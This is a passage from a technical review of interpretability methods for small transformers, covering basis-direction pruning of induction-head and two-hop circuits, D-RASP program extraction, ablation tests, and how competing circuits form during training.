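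A more direct test is to run the network on its projected weights alone. Musat and colleagues did this for two five-layer networks trained on two-hop induction. Accuracy rose from 0.938 to 0.953 in one and stayed at 0.906 in the other. The proof did not guarantee this result, because they had trained the networks with AdamW.

### Deleting directions

In 2025, Muşat and colleagues could read the circuit from the sizes of the coefficients. At the end of training, three of the 19 were clearly larger than the rest, and they were the three that make up an induction head. Size is a less reliable guide in a deeper network, where a small coefficient can tip a softmax between two close scores and a large one can belong to a head whose output nothing reads. The 2026 algorithm therefore tests each direction by its effect on the loss:

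1. Replace the trained weights with their projection, and compute the loss on a fixed batch of test sequences.
2. Delete each remaining direction provisionally, in random order, and compute the loss without it.
3. Delete for good the direction whose removal gives the lowest loss, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when even the cheapest deletion would bring the loss up to a set limit τ.

The algorithm returns the surviving directions in order of importance, measured by how much deleting each one from the finished circuit would raise the loss.

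Step 2 needs one run of the network per remaining direction, so pruning all 1,428 could take about a million runs. Musat and colleagues shorten this with a second parameter, ρ, which they set to 1.01. When a provisional deletion leaves the loss at no more than 1.01 times its current value, the algorithm keeps that deletion and skips the rest of the round. With this shortcut, the search takes minutes on one GPU, while training the network took a few hours on eight.

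The shortcut makes the result depend partly on the random order, because the algorithm accepts the first deletion that raises the loss only slightly, rather than finding the one that raises it least. Small increases also compound, so 70 deletions that each raise the loss by 1% would double it. When two directions have the same function, deleting either one has little effect while the other remains, so the random order can determine which of them appears in the circuit. ACDC has a similar weakness, but it tries each edge only once, whereas this algorithm can retry a direction after deleting others.

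Musat and colleagues set τ to 100 without giving a unit. The limit plausibly applies to the loss summed over the batch. It can hardly apply to the average loss per sequence, because a network that gave all 48 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have an average loss of ln 48, or about 3.9, so a limit of 100 would allow the algorithm to delete everything. All the accuracies they report are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a batch of 64 sequences. The limit would then be about 1.6 per sequence, somewhat less than half the loss from uniform guessing. Anyone who repeats the experiment will have to settle this first, since τ determines how many directions survive.

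### The two-hop networks

Musat and colleagues trained five-layer networks with one head per layer for 50,000 steps on two-hop induction, in which the network must continue "[b c] [e f] [a b] [a]" with c. Each sequence had nine blocks and contained only rare tokens.

Deep look-ups are hard to learn from scratch, and the training data helped in two ways. The target was the end of the first hop as often as the end of the second, which let the network learn the easier step on the way to the harder one. The blocks of a chain always came in reverse order, with [b c] before [a b], which affects which circuits can work because tokens cannot attend to later ones.

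Pruning left five directions in one network (network A) and seven in the other (network B). None uses the partner map C, as expected for networks that saw only rare tokens. Musat and colleagues, rather than the algorithm, labeled four directions in each network "essential" and the rest "aiding". The essential directions resemble a textbook chain of induction heads.

### Network A: looking up the answer in advance

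| Layer | Query side | Relation | Key side | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | own position | one back | own position | +2.35 |
| 2 | own token | same | token copied in by layer 1 | +2.68 |
| 3 | own token | same | token copied in by layer 1 | +5.79 |
| Output | reads the token that arrived through layers 2 and 3 | | | +2.94 |
| 2 (aiding) | own token | same | own token | −0.47 |

On "[b c] [e f] [a b] [a]", layer 1 copies each block's opening token into the position after it. The position of c then holds a copy of b, and the position of b in [a b] holds a copy of a.

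In layer 2, the b in [a b] attends to the c, whose position holds a copy of b, and copies the c into its own position. The final a is not yet involved. In layer 3, the final a attends to that same b, whose position holds a copy of a. It copies everything stored there, including the c, which the output matrix then reads.

The table rules out a more obvious circuit, in which the final a fetches b in layer 2 and then uses it as the query in layer 3 to find c. In that circuit, the query side of layer 3 would read the token that layer 2 retrieved, but in network A it reads the position's own token. Both circuits use heads 1, 2 and 3, so a list of heads would not distinguish them. If [a b] came before [b c] in new data, network A's circuit should fail because the b in [a b] could not look ahead to find c, but the more obvious circuit should still work.

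The aiding direction has a negative coefficient, so it lowers the score between positions that have the same token. This includes the score between each position and itself, and between the b in [a b] and the b in [b c]. Lowering these scores leaves more of layer 2's attention for the c.

### Network B: going back to a remembered position

| Layer | Query side | Relation | Key side | Coefficient |
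|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | own position | one back | own position | +2.94 |
| 3 | own token | same | token copied in by layer 1 | +9.24 |
| 4 | position retrieved by layer 3 | one back | position copied in by layer 1 | +3.68 |
| Output | reads the token that arrived through layers 3 and 4 | | | +1.42 |
| 2 (aiding) | own token | same | token copied in by layer 1 | +3.81 |
| 3 (aiding) | position that reached it through layers 1 and 2 | same | own position | −1.33 |
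| 4 (aiding) | token retrieved by layer 3 | same | own token | +1.14 |

Layer 1 does the same as in network A. Layer 3 then performs both look-ups at once, at different positions in the sequence. The b in [a b] finds the c and copies it in, while the final a finds the b in [a b].

The final a attended to the right position too early, before the c was there to copy. But it also retrieved b's position vector along with the token b. Layer 4 uses this vector as an address and compares it with the position vectors that layer 1 copied in. The b in [a b] has a copy of the position just before its own, so it fits the relation "one back", and the final a attends to it again. The c is there by now, and layer 4 copies it to the final a, where the output matrix reads it. The address identifies a single block because every block has its own random positional offset.

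The aiding directions support the same steps. Layer 2 makes the match on tokens that layer 3 will make again, and thereby tells the final a where the earlier a stands. Layer 3 uses this, with a negative coefficient, to keep its attention off the earlier a and on the b that follows it. In layer 4, the final a also looks for positions whose own token is b, which gives it a second way to find the b in [a b]. (It also raises the score of the b in [b c], so it could not replace the address.)

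### How much the aiding directions contribute

| Weights kept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| All 1,428 basis directions | 0.906 | 0.953 |
| Directions left after pruning | 0.844 (5 directions) | 0.922 (7 directions) |
| Essential directions only | 0.719 (4 directions) | 0.594 (4 directions) |

Musat and colleagues call the gain from the aiding directions marginal in their main text, but in their appendix they report that accuracy in network B falls from 0.922 to 0.594 without them, and they call the gain much more than a slight refinement. The figures support the appendix. If the batch had 64 sequences, the three aiding directions in network B account for 21 correct answers, and the single one in network A, with its coefficient of −0.47, accounts for eight. A circuit diagram with only the four essential directions would show how an answer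 can reach the output but would omit much of what makes the network reliable.

By the same count, network B got only one more sequence right after projection, which could easily be chance. After pruning, network A gave four fewer correct answers and network B two fewer. These figures may slightly understate the losses if the same batch was used to guide the pruning and to measure accuracy. Accuracy alone can't show how closely such circuits match ones that researchers have worked out by hand.

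### From circuits to programs

In network A, the four essential directions amount to a short program:

- previous(i) = the token just before position i
- following(i) = the token at the position j where previous(j) = token(i)
- answer(i) = following(j), for the position j where previous(j) = token(i)
- output answer(i) for the last position i

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) uses a different method to extract programs of this kind from trained transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and the paper uses its own version, D-RASP. The method first translates the whole network into a program that computes exactly the same function, assuming that a linear function can replace each layer normalization, an operation that rescales the residual stream. Every path that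 information can take through the network becomes a variable, and every key–query matrix becomes a set of tables whose rows and columns represent tokens or positions.

The full program is too long to read. A four-layer network with four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, translates into 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore expand and prune the program in stages, using trainable gates that switch parts of it off. They then try to replace each remaining table with an entry from a library of simple ones, such as "same token" or "one position back". The program for the most frequent character shrinks to three lines, which count the tokens and use the counts as scores.

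On the induction head the two methods agree. Huang and colleagues trained a network to copy strings in which no token occurs twice, and their program has the same three steps as the three basis directions:

| Step | Basis direction | Operation in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | M | select the position where key = query − 1, and store its token |
| Layer 2 | I V₁⁺ | select the position whose stored token equals the current token, and retrieve its own token |
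| Output | I V₂⁺ | pass the retrieved token to the output through a scaled identity matrix |

The program also has special rules for starting and ending the copy, because this task requires a whole string instead of one token.

Musat and colleagues note that their basis is similar to the variables in D-RASP. The simple matrices come from different sources, though. Huang and colleagues chose their library by hand, and a table that matches no entry stays in the program for a person to interpret. Musat and colleagues derive their matrices from the symmetries of the task, and the projection discards whatever doesn't fit as the off-manifold remainder.

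In a network that sorts numbers, Huang and colleagues found a table whose scores are highest for keys slightly larger than the query, so each number attends to the next larger one. This pattern depends on the order of the numbers, and renaming them arbitrarily would destroy it. Neither I nor C can express such a table, but it is easy to read in D-RASP. The network's MLP then turns the resulting mixture into a single choice. D-RASP can describe this step too, but the 1,428 directions can't, because they cover only attention layers and the output matrix.

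The two methods also have different standards for success. Huang and colleagues accept a program if it makes the same predictions as the original network on at least 90% of inputs, at every position where the network was trained. Musat and colleagues measure the loss on the task, so a pruned circuit may differ from the network as long as its answers are good. This can remove noise that hurts the network's performance, but an accuracy of 0.922 then doesn't measure how often the circuit and network agree. Huang and colleagues also vary the pressure to prune and plot the program's length against its agreement with the network, whereas Musat and colleagues report a single limit.

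Huang and colleagues tested D-RASP more broadly, on ordinarily trained networks with MLPs, using 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules, such as correctly nested brackets). They trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. Networks generalized to the longer inputs on eight of the algorithmic tasks and 14 of the formal languages. The method extracted programs from these networks on all eight tasks but only nine of the languages. It never extracted a program from a network that failed on longer inputs, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that those networks contain no short program. That inference is less certain because extraction also failed on five languages where a network generalized. The method can miss a program for other reasons, such as when no linear function can replace a layer normalization.

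## Checks against circuits found by hand

Pruning always leaves some set of directions, and the pruned network can give good answers even if the trained network worked differently. Researchers can check a detected circuit with four kinds of test:

- Agreement: compare the circuit with a mechanism that someone worked out by other means.
- Sufficiency: keep the detected directions, delete everything else, and see whether the network still performs the task.
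- Necessity: delete one detected direction and see whether performance collapses.
- Retraining: start from an untrained network, let only the detected directions change, and see whether training leads to the same solution.

A circuit can pass one test and fail another. For example, if two heads do the same job, a circuit with both is sufficient, but neither head is necessary. Together, the 2025 and 2026 papers cover all four tests for the induction head. For two-hop induction, the evidence is mostly about sufficiency.

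### A network read without the directions

The clearest agreement is in the small network that Muşat and colleagues interpreted by hand in 2025. They rewrote its weights in terms of tokens and positions without using the 19 directions of their theorem, so their interpretation doesn't depend on the theorem being right. The network also violates several of the theorem's assumptions. It starts from random weights, has separate query and key matrices, learns its output–value maps, and adds each layer's output to the residual stream instead of appending it. They trained it with AdamW for 300 steps, with 512 new sequences per step. Each sequence had eight item–label pairs and a query.

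The rewriting loses nothing, unlike a projection onto basis directions. Only four kinds of vector enter this network's residual stream: the embeddings, head 1's copies of them, head 2's copies of them, and head 2's copies of head 1's copies. With 32 tokens and 32 positions, each kind spans at most 64 dimensions, so together they span at most 256 of the 2,048 dimensions. Tables of scores for these vectors therefore cover every input the network can receive.

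Muşat and colleagues did not compute how much of each matrix lies in the stripe that matches the induction head, so the agreement is easy to see in the plots but not quantified.

In the theorem's simplified network, the loss fell as the three largest of the 19 coefficients grew. Of the 969 possible sets of three, this was the one that makes up an induction head. The three coefficients also correspond exactly to the parameters of a model that Gautam Reddy proposed in 2023. Reddy wrote down the attention scores of an induction head directly, without deriving them from a network's weights.

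### Keeping four directions and deleting the rest

Musat and colleagues ran their main ablation test on the two-layer, width-128 network they had trained for 250 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent from a single random seed. The network had to complete the last of five pairs by using an earlier occurrence of the same pair. Its vocabulary had 16 common tokens and 64 rare ones, and tokens in the training sequences were rare with probability 0.9.

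They plotted all 28 coefficients during training, and only four grew appreciably:

- α, in layer 1: attend to the previous position.
- β, in layer 2: match the current token against the tokens that layer 1 copied in.
- γ, in the output matrix: output the token that layer 2 retrieved.
- δ, in the output matrix: output the current token's permanent partner, without using attention.

The first three form the induction head, and δ alone forms the in-weights circuit. Musat and colleagues then deleted everything in the trained weights except a chosen subset of the four, and measured the loss on the training task and the accuracy on two tests. The in-context test uses only rare tokens, so the network has to find the answer in the sequence. The in-weights test uses only common tokens and leaves the correct pair out of the context, so the network has to rely on the permanent pairing.

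| Weights kept | Loss | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained weights | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ, δ | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β, γ | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ | 4.34 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| α, β | 4.38 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| α, γ | 3.99 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| β, γ | 7.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The induction head passes the sufficiency test. With α, β and γ alone, in-context accuracy is 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the full network. If each accuracy comes from eight batches of 256 sequences, as in the measurements during training, the standard error is about 0.01, so the difference could be due to chance.

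It also passes a necessity test, since no two of the three directions reach an in-context accuracy above 0.05. The losses in these rows closely fit the proposed mechanism. Without γ (or δ), the output matrix is zero, so the network gives all 80 tokens the same probability. The loss should then be ln 80, or 4.38, which matches the table. The in-weights accuracy of 0.06 in the same row would also be expected if the software broke every tie in favour of the same common token, since one in 16 is 0.0625.

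Without β, layer 2 attends equally to all nine positions and returns the average of the context. This slightly raises the scores of all tokens in the sequence, including the correct answer, and the loss of 3.99 is slightly better than guessing. But the query token occurs twice, so it normally scores higher than the correct answer.

The loss of 7.47 without α is far worse than guessing. Suppose the input is "a b c d e f g h c", so the answer is d. Without α, layer 1 copies into each position an equal mixture of all the tokens up to and including that position. The mixture is one third c at the first c, but only one quarter c at d. Layer 2 attends more to positions with more c in their mixture, so it attends more to the first c than to the d after it, and γ then raises the logit of c. The network therefore gives a wrong answer with some confidence.

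In these rows, Musat and colleagues delete a direction from a circuit after removing the rest of the network. A stricter test of necessity would delete a direction such as α but keep all the other trained weights, because some of them might be able to take over its function. They do not report that test. They also chose the four directions from the plotted coefficients instead of running the pruning algorithm, so the table is stronger evidence for what the directions mean than for the search.

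### A lower loss and a hidden circuit

Deleting nearly all of the network's weights lowered the loss from 1.41 to 1.06, so the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) rose from about 24% to 35%. In-context accuracy hardly changed. The loss probably fell because the deleted weights were mostly left over from the random start and added noise to the logits. The noise seldom changed which token ranked first, but it lowered the probability of the correct token.

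The step that lowered the loss also lowered in-weights accuracy from 0.22 to 0.14, so something outside the four directions was contributing to that accuracy. The lower loss therefore does not mean that the circuit describes the network more accurately. A row for all 28 directions would show whether the contribution came from the other 24 or from the off-manifold remainder, but the table does not include one.

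The row for δ is more surprising, because this direction alone gives an in-weights accuracy of 0.99, while the full network reaches only 0.22. The permanent pairs are therefore stored in the trained weights, but the rest of the network usually overrides them. In the in-weights test, the context doesn't contain the correct pair, but the induction head still attends somewhere and copies a token, which often gets a higher logit than the correct partner. With α, β and γ in place, adding δ raises in-weights accuracy only from 0.10 to 0.14.

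Accuracy may also overstate the strength of δ, because even a small positive δ ranks the partner first when no other direction affects the output. The loss of 4.34 is barely below the loss from guessing, partly because δ can help only with the tokens called "common", which are rare in the training data.

The coefficients show that this network learned more about the pairs than its behaviour suggests. Pruning would probably miss δ, because deleting it from the four-direction network lowers the loss from 1.06 to 1.03. An algorithm that removes whatever raises the loss least would delete δ long before the induction head. ACDC also tends to drop components that work against the measured behaviour. Users can look for such circuits by checking the coefficients before pruning, or by pruning again on data where the hidden circuit would help, such as sequences made only of common tokens.

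### Training only the detected directions

Weights that a finished circuit doesn't use may still have helped it form. To test this, Muşat and colleagues trained their simplified network again but allowed only the three coefficients of the induction head to change. The coefficients grew much as before, but slightly sooner. The team repeated the comparison with other vector lengths and numbers of pairs.

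This supports their decision to ignore the other 16 coefficients when calculating training times. Their measurements of those times can't test that decision, because they also trained only the three coefficients in those experiments.

Musat and colleagues did the same in the two-layer network, deleting everything except α, β, γ and δ from the weights after every step of gradient descent. In-context and in-weights accuracy then developed much as they had in the unrestricted network, although the weights could now change in only four dimensions instead of 49,152. Both papers compare plotted curves without measuring the distance between them.

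They interpret the four directions as a winning ticket. Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the full network's performance when trained alone. This subnetwork is normally a selection of individual weights, but here it consists of four patterns, each spread over many weights. They found these patterns after training, so the experiment doesn't show that one can identify the winning ticket from the random starting weights.

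Retraining shows that a circuit can form independently of the rest of the network, but not that a particular network uses that circuit, because training inside the directions of another working circuit might succeed just as well. The test is therefore most useful alongside ablation of the original network.

Training the two-hop network B along only its four essential directions could also show whether it needs the three aiding ones. The network lost much of its accuracy without the aiding directions, but the four essential coefficients had grown while those directions were present. If the essential directions were trained alone, their coefficients might settle at different values and make the aiding directions unnecessary. Musat and colleagues do not report this experiment.

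### Two-hop circuits and earlier descriptions

Musat and colleagues did not reverse-engineer networks A and B by hand, so we can compare the detected circuits only with descriptions of how other transformers perform similar tasks.

One description comes from a theory paper, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024), which defines a task with k hops. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the first hop starts from the final a, finds the most recent earlier a, and moves to the b after it. The second hop starts from that b, finds the most recent b before it, and moves to the c after that. Each hop ends further back in the sequence. The blocks in the training data of networks A and B have the same order, with [b c] before [a b].

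A transformer with one head per layer can provably perform k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. By this formula, three layers are enough for two hops, and six are enough for 16. The number of layers grows slowly because a transformer can perform look-ups at all positions at once. Once every position has found the token one hop away, another layer can let each position read what its target has found, which doubles the number of hops.

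Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on mixtures of up to 16 hops. A six-layer network performed well on up to 16 hops, a five-layer network on up to eight, and a four-layer network on up to four. The attention patterns corresponded closely to the intermediate positions of the chain.

The detected circuits follow the same parallel scheme. In both networks, the b in [a b] finds c before the final a copies c from that b. Each network has essential directions in three attention layers, the number the formula gives for two hops.

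The detected circuits match the proof only in the general plan of the computation. The proof lets a transformer apply any function to a vector before comparing it with another, but the detected circuits use only linear maps and are correct on only part of the test sequences.

The other description comes from trained networks. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out circuits for chains of three hops by hand, before the two papers on invariant manifolds. The networks were three transformers with 12 layers and one head per layer, trained to output every token along the chain. The analysis went head by head:

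1. Plot where the head attends on several inputs and propose mechanisms that would explain the pattern.
2. Replace the head's attention with the pattern that each mechanism predicts, and keep the simplest mechanism that leaves the error below 0.05.
3. When every head has an explanation, make all the replacements together and measure the error again.
4. Remove the remaining attention paths one at a time, to check that the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

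The error is the mean squared difference between the output and the correct vectors. A network that always output zero would have an error of about 1. The trained networks had errors below 0.01, and their errors stayed below 0.05 after all the replacements. Removing another path raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, except when the path belonged to the first useful head.

Each of the three networks used only four of its 12 heads, and three would have been enough. In one network, for instance, a single head could have replaced the heads in layers 7 and 11. In all three, the first useful head connected the second token of each pair to the first, as layer 1 does in networks A and B. The later parts of the circuits differed a great deal.

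Muşat also analyzed a 24-layer network trained on chains of four hops and found several paths connecting the same positions. Keeping only the circuit raised the network's error from 0.031 to 0.045.

These findings make two features of the automatic results more credible. The hand-analyzed networks differed from one another, so finding different circuits for the same task in networks A and B need not mean the detector is unreliable. Some duplication is also normal, so the aiding directions are not necessarily errors of the search.

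The hand analysis can't confirm the most detailed claims, though, because several rules can produce the same attention map. According to the detected circuit, layer 4 of network B finds the b in [a b] mainly by matching positions, with a smaller contribution from matching tokens. Both rules would make the final a attend to the same place. To separate them, one could change the position vectors of a block halfway through the network without changing its tokens, and check whether layer 4 still finds the b.

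### What takes the place of a deleted part

Muşat found that the first useful head was almost unnecessary, since replacing its attention with equal attention to all positions raised the error only to between 0.05 and 0.1. But in the two-layer network of Musat and colleagues, deleting α, which does the same job as that head, reduced in-context accuracy from 0.75 to 0.03.

The two ablations use different tasks and networks, but they also measure different things. The first head's main function is to direct the attention of the later heads, and Muşat had already fixed that attention to the correct positions, so this function was no longer needed. Muşat similarly concludes from the numbers that the first head enables the later steps but does not contribute directly to the output. In the other experiment, layer 2 still had to compute its attention from what layer 1 had copied, so without α it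 attended to the wrong place. Whether a component looks necessary can thus depend on what the researcher holds fixed.

The effect of setting a coefficient to zero also depends on the matrix. In the output matrix, it removes a contribution to the logits. In a key–query matrix, it removes part of what makes the head attend to some positions more than others, but the head still copies something. If no other directions remain, the head copies an average, and this unfamiliar mixture can account for part of the drop in performance. This is why the two-layer circuit without α does worse than random guessing.

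One could instead replace the head's attention with its attention on a different input, as in activation patching, or let each position attend only to itself. Muşat did the latter for some of the idle heads and used equal attention for others. Musat and colleagues always set coefficients to zero, and did not test whether another replacement would make the pruning algorithm find a different circuit.

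### Comparing a detector with a known answer

Researchers test other circuit detectors more directly, by comparing the detected parts with a list they trust. They measure precision, the share of detected parts that belong to the known circuit, and recall, the share of the known circuit that the detector found. For example, ACDC had a precision of 100% on the task with the years, since every edge it kept belonged to the known circuit, but this does not show how many known edges it missed.

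Musat and colleagues report neither number for networks A and B. They label directions "essential" according to what one would expect from a chain of induction heads, so four essential directions in each network should not count as a score of four out of four.

Accuracy after pruning can't replace a match score. It comes from the same kind of test as the faithfulness scores of ACDC and EAP, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that those scores sometimes rank the worse of two circuits higher.

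A published circuit can also be incomplete, which would make a correct detection look like an error. Researchers can avoid this by writing a program and compiling it into a transformer's weights, so that they know the right circuit in advance. Basis directions make this especially easy. One could choose coefficients for α, β and γ, set the other 25 to zero, add random noise to the weights, and run the detector. Repeating this with other circuits and more noise would give precision and recall, and show how large the off-manifold remainder can become before the results go wrong. Musat and colleagues do not report such a test.

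A method whose directions come from a restricted class of tasks doesn't fit easily into benchmarks such as MIB. A smaller comparison would still be possible, because the directions translate into the edges ACDC uses. If the key side of a direction in layer 2 reads what layer 1 copied in, the corresponding edge runs from head 1 to the key input of head 2.

Such a comparison would also test Musat and colleagues' claim that their method detects aiding directions that head-level detectors would miss. They did not run any other detector on networks A and B. In network A, the aiding direction compares a position's own token with the own tokens of other positions. The essential direction in layer 2 takes its keys from head 1, so the aiding direction needs another edge, from the original embeddings to the key input of head 2. ACDC could in principle find that edge, but it would not reveal that the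 coefficient is negative.

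## Telling competing circuits apart

More than one circuit can often solve the same task. The two-layer network had learned both an induction head (coefficients α, β and γ) and an in-weights circuit (coefficient δ). Musat and colleagues prove that a fully grown δ slows the growth of the induction head and calculate by how much.

### How in-weights learning slows the induction head

The effect depends on two frequencies in the training data. The first, f_r, is the probability that a token is rare and so has no permanent partner. The other, f_v, is the probability that a common token precedes something other than its partner, as when "Baker" follows "Alan". When δ is very large, the gradient that makes α, β and γ grow together shrinks to a fraction

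f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of what it would be without δ. With f_r = 0.1 and f_v = 0.2, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

For a single sequence, this gradient is a sum over all tokens x of (pₓ − yₓ) Jₓ. Here pₓ is the probability the network gives to x, yₓ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and Jₓ is the rate at which strengthening the induction head changes the logit of x. δ changes the probabilities but not Jₓ, because it acts on the current token directly and bypasses both attention layers. Its effect depends on the query:

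| Query | Share of the data | In the example | Gradient left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | f_r | 10% | all |
| Common token, usual partner follows | (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) | 72% | almost none |
| Common token, something else follows | (1 − f_r) f_v | 18% | almost all |

For a rare token, δ adds nothing to the logits. When the usual partner follows, δ already gives the correct token a probability close to 1, so the error that drives the induction head, pₓ − yₓ, is close to zero for every token. When another token follows, δ gives nearly all the probability to the wrong token. The proof assumes a large vocabulary, so the correct token would have a tiny probability even without δ, and the error is about as large as it would be without δ.

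If the fraction stayed at 0.28 throughout, the induction head would take about 3.6 times as long to form. But the proof also assumes that γ stays moderate while the vocabulary grows, so the induction head's own predictions are still weak. The fraction therefore describes the beginning of the head's growth better than the end.

The example also shows a problem with assuming that δ is very large, because gradient descent would not make it so when f_v = 0.2. Before the induction head contributes anything, the loss on common tokens is lowest when the network assigns the partner a probability of 0.8, its true frequency. Queries with the usual partner then keep a fifth of their error and contribute another 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.14. By this estimate, the induction head would receive about 42% of its gradient rather than 28%.

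A further assumption is that the query's usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the context. Musat and colleagues note that their own data violate this, which adds an error of order n(1 − f_r)/|Vᶜ|, where n is the number of blocks in the context and |Vᶜ| is the number of common tokens. With four pairs, 16 common tokens and f_r = 0.1, this expression is 0.225, nearly as large as the 0.28 it would correct. (The proof leaves open the constant in front of it.)

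The two-layer network is a weak test of the theorem. Its tokens were rare with probability 0.9, so even a saturated δ could have reduced the gradient by at most 10%. Musat and colleagues describe δ as saturating well before the other three coefficients had moved much, but the loss of 4.34 with δ alone is evidence against this. If δ doesn't help predict rare tokens, as the proof assumes, that loss means it gave the correct partner of a common token a probability of only about 2%. A better test would measure the gradient directly in networks trained with few rare tokens.

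When the two circuits in a trained network disagree, γ and δ help show which one determines the answer. Both belong to the output matrix, so we can compare them directly. If token vectors have length one, the in-weights circuit adds δ to the partner's logit, and the induction head adds γ times the share of layer 2's attention that goes to the token being copied. Suppose γ = 6 and δ = 4. With an attention share of 0.5, the induction head adds 3 and the partner ranks first. With a share of 0.8, it adds 4.8 and the token from the context ranks first. The share depends on α and β, so we need all four coefficients to predict the answer.

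### Repeated pairs speed it up

Texts tend to mention a name many times or not at all, a property called burstiness. Musat and colleagues measure it by b, the number of times the pair that answers the query occurs in the context. For example, "a b, g h, a b, a" has b = 2. They prove that the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large as with a single occurrence when the number of blocks in the context, n, is much larger than b. The relative error is of order b/n, so the result is accurate for three occurrences among 100 blocks but may be inaccurate for two among four.

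The proof splits the gradient into one contribution per block. Blocks with unrelated tokens contribute zero on average, and each copy of the relevant pair contributes the same amount. All the blocks share the denominator of layer 2's softmax, and in a long context the unrelated blocks determine its size, so a few more copies hardly change it. Once the head attends almost entirely to the relevant pair, however, the copies split a fixed amount of attention, so doubling their number no longer doubles the gradient.

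The proof considers only rare tokens, but Musat and colleagues state that the two effects multiply. In the ideal case, b = 3 would raise the fraction from 0.28 to 0.84 and almost cancel the slowdown from δ.

### Three possible induction heads

Two circuits can also compete when both do in-context learning. An induction head needs two attention layers, so a network with three layers and one head per layer has three ways to build one:

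| Circuit | Attends to the previous position | Matches the current token | Output reads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | layer 1 (α) | layer 2 (β) | layer 2 (γ) |
| 1–3 | layer 1 (α) | layer 3 (β′) | layer 3 (γ′) |
| 2–3 | layer 2 (α′) | layer 3 (β″) | layer 3 (γ′) |

Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such networks, using only rare tokens so that no in-weights circuit could help. They drew the starting values of β and β″ at random between 0 and 0.6 and started everything else at zero. After every step, they removed everything from the weights except the seven coefficients in the table. They trained each network for at most 12,000 steps, stopping early if its loss fell below 0.5.

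They kept only one circuit's three coefficients at a time, measured the loss on a fixed batch of sequences, and called the circuit with the lowest loss the winner. They then plotted each network at its starting values of β and β″, coloured by its winner.

The circuit with the largest starting weight doesn't always win. Circuit 2–3 does tend to win when β″ starts large, but circuit 1–3 won in part of the map even though all three of its coefficients start at zero. A larger β even seemed to help circuit 1–3, although that circuit doesn't use β. Circuit 1–2 seemed to need a large β″ as well as a large β to win, although β″ belongs to circuit 2–3.

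Musat and colleagues propose an explanation based on which circuits are compatible. Circuits 1–2 and 1–3 can grow together because both use α and they match tokens in different layers. Circuit 2–3 conflicts with both. It requires layer 2 to attend to the previous position, while circuit 1–2 requires layer 2 to match tokens. It also requires layer 3 to match against layer 2's copies, while circuit 1–3 requires layer 3 to match against layer 1's. A large β″ strengthens circuit 2–3 early in training, which may hold back circuit 1–3 and let circuit 1–2 win.

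The borders on the map fit this explanation. They are sharp wherever circuit 2–3 meets one of the others, so a slight change in the starting weights can change which circuit the network learns. The border between circuits 1–2 and 1–3 is gradual, and networks near it may contain a mixture of the two. The map would not show this because the test assigns each network a single circuit, but the coefficients would, since β and β′ would both be large. A search over heads can tell the three circuits apart when only one is present, because each uses a different pair of heads, but it would show a mixture only as a network that uses all three heads.

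For 12 of the random starts, Musat and colleagues also plotted the loss and all seven coefficients during training. The coefficients that grow together show which circuit is forming, and Musat and colleagues say the plots appear to support their account. They did not test that account by intervening, for example by setting β″ to zero partway through training to see whether circuit 1–3 recovers. The map also varies only two starting values and confines training to seven directions, so it can't show which circuit is likely to form from an ordinary random start.

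It is also hard to predict which circuit will dominate in less restricted networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer, and all eight heads in layer 2 came to behave like induction heads to some extent. Each of these heads could also learn the task when it was the only one of the eight switched on during training. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form in the full network and became the strongest there. But the head that formed second in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone.

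### Circuits that are only partly formed

Training may also stop before any circuit is complete. In the simplified 2025 network of Muşat and colleagues, γ reaches one half first, after a time of order N for N pairs in the context. β and then α follow after times of order N². Their proof assumes that only these three coefficients change, starting from zero, and that training follows the population gradient in infinitely small steps. It also needs at least 2N dimensions so that all the input vectors can be at right angles to one another. The network needs an induction head even though the query always repeats the last item, because the position vectors are random and don't indicate which pair is last.

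We can check the time for γ with a short calculation. Layer 2 starts by retrieving the average m of all 2N + 1 tokens. The correct label y is one of them, so y · m = 1/(2N + 1). The network outputs γm and its loss is |y − γm|². For large N, gradient descent then gives

dγ/dt ≈ (1 − γ)/N,

so γ reaches one half after a time of about 0.69 N.

The best value of γ lowers the loss by only a fraction 1/(2N + 3), for example from 1 to 0.96 with ten pairs. A network can therefore have a large γ and still be unable to do the task at all.

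β grows more slowly because two weak effects multiply. Layer 2 gives the correct label's position only about 1/(2N) of its attention, and the item that layer 1 should have copied there makes up only about 1/(2N) of what it did copy. The gradient for β is proportional to both, and so to 1/N². Once β and γ are in place, attending to the previous position in layer 1 lowers the loss considerably, and α grows quickly. For large N, doubling the number of pairs doubles the time for γ and quadruples the time for the whole induction head.

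If γ is large but α and β are small, the network may be partway through forming an induction head. The pruning algorithm can't find it, because it deletes directions only while the loss is below its limit τ. If a half-trained network starts above that limit, the algorithm stops at once and returns every direction. The coefficients are more informative, especially when measured at several points in training, since a single measurement can't show whether α and β are about to grow.

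### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

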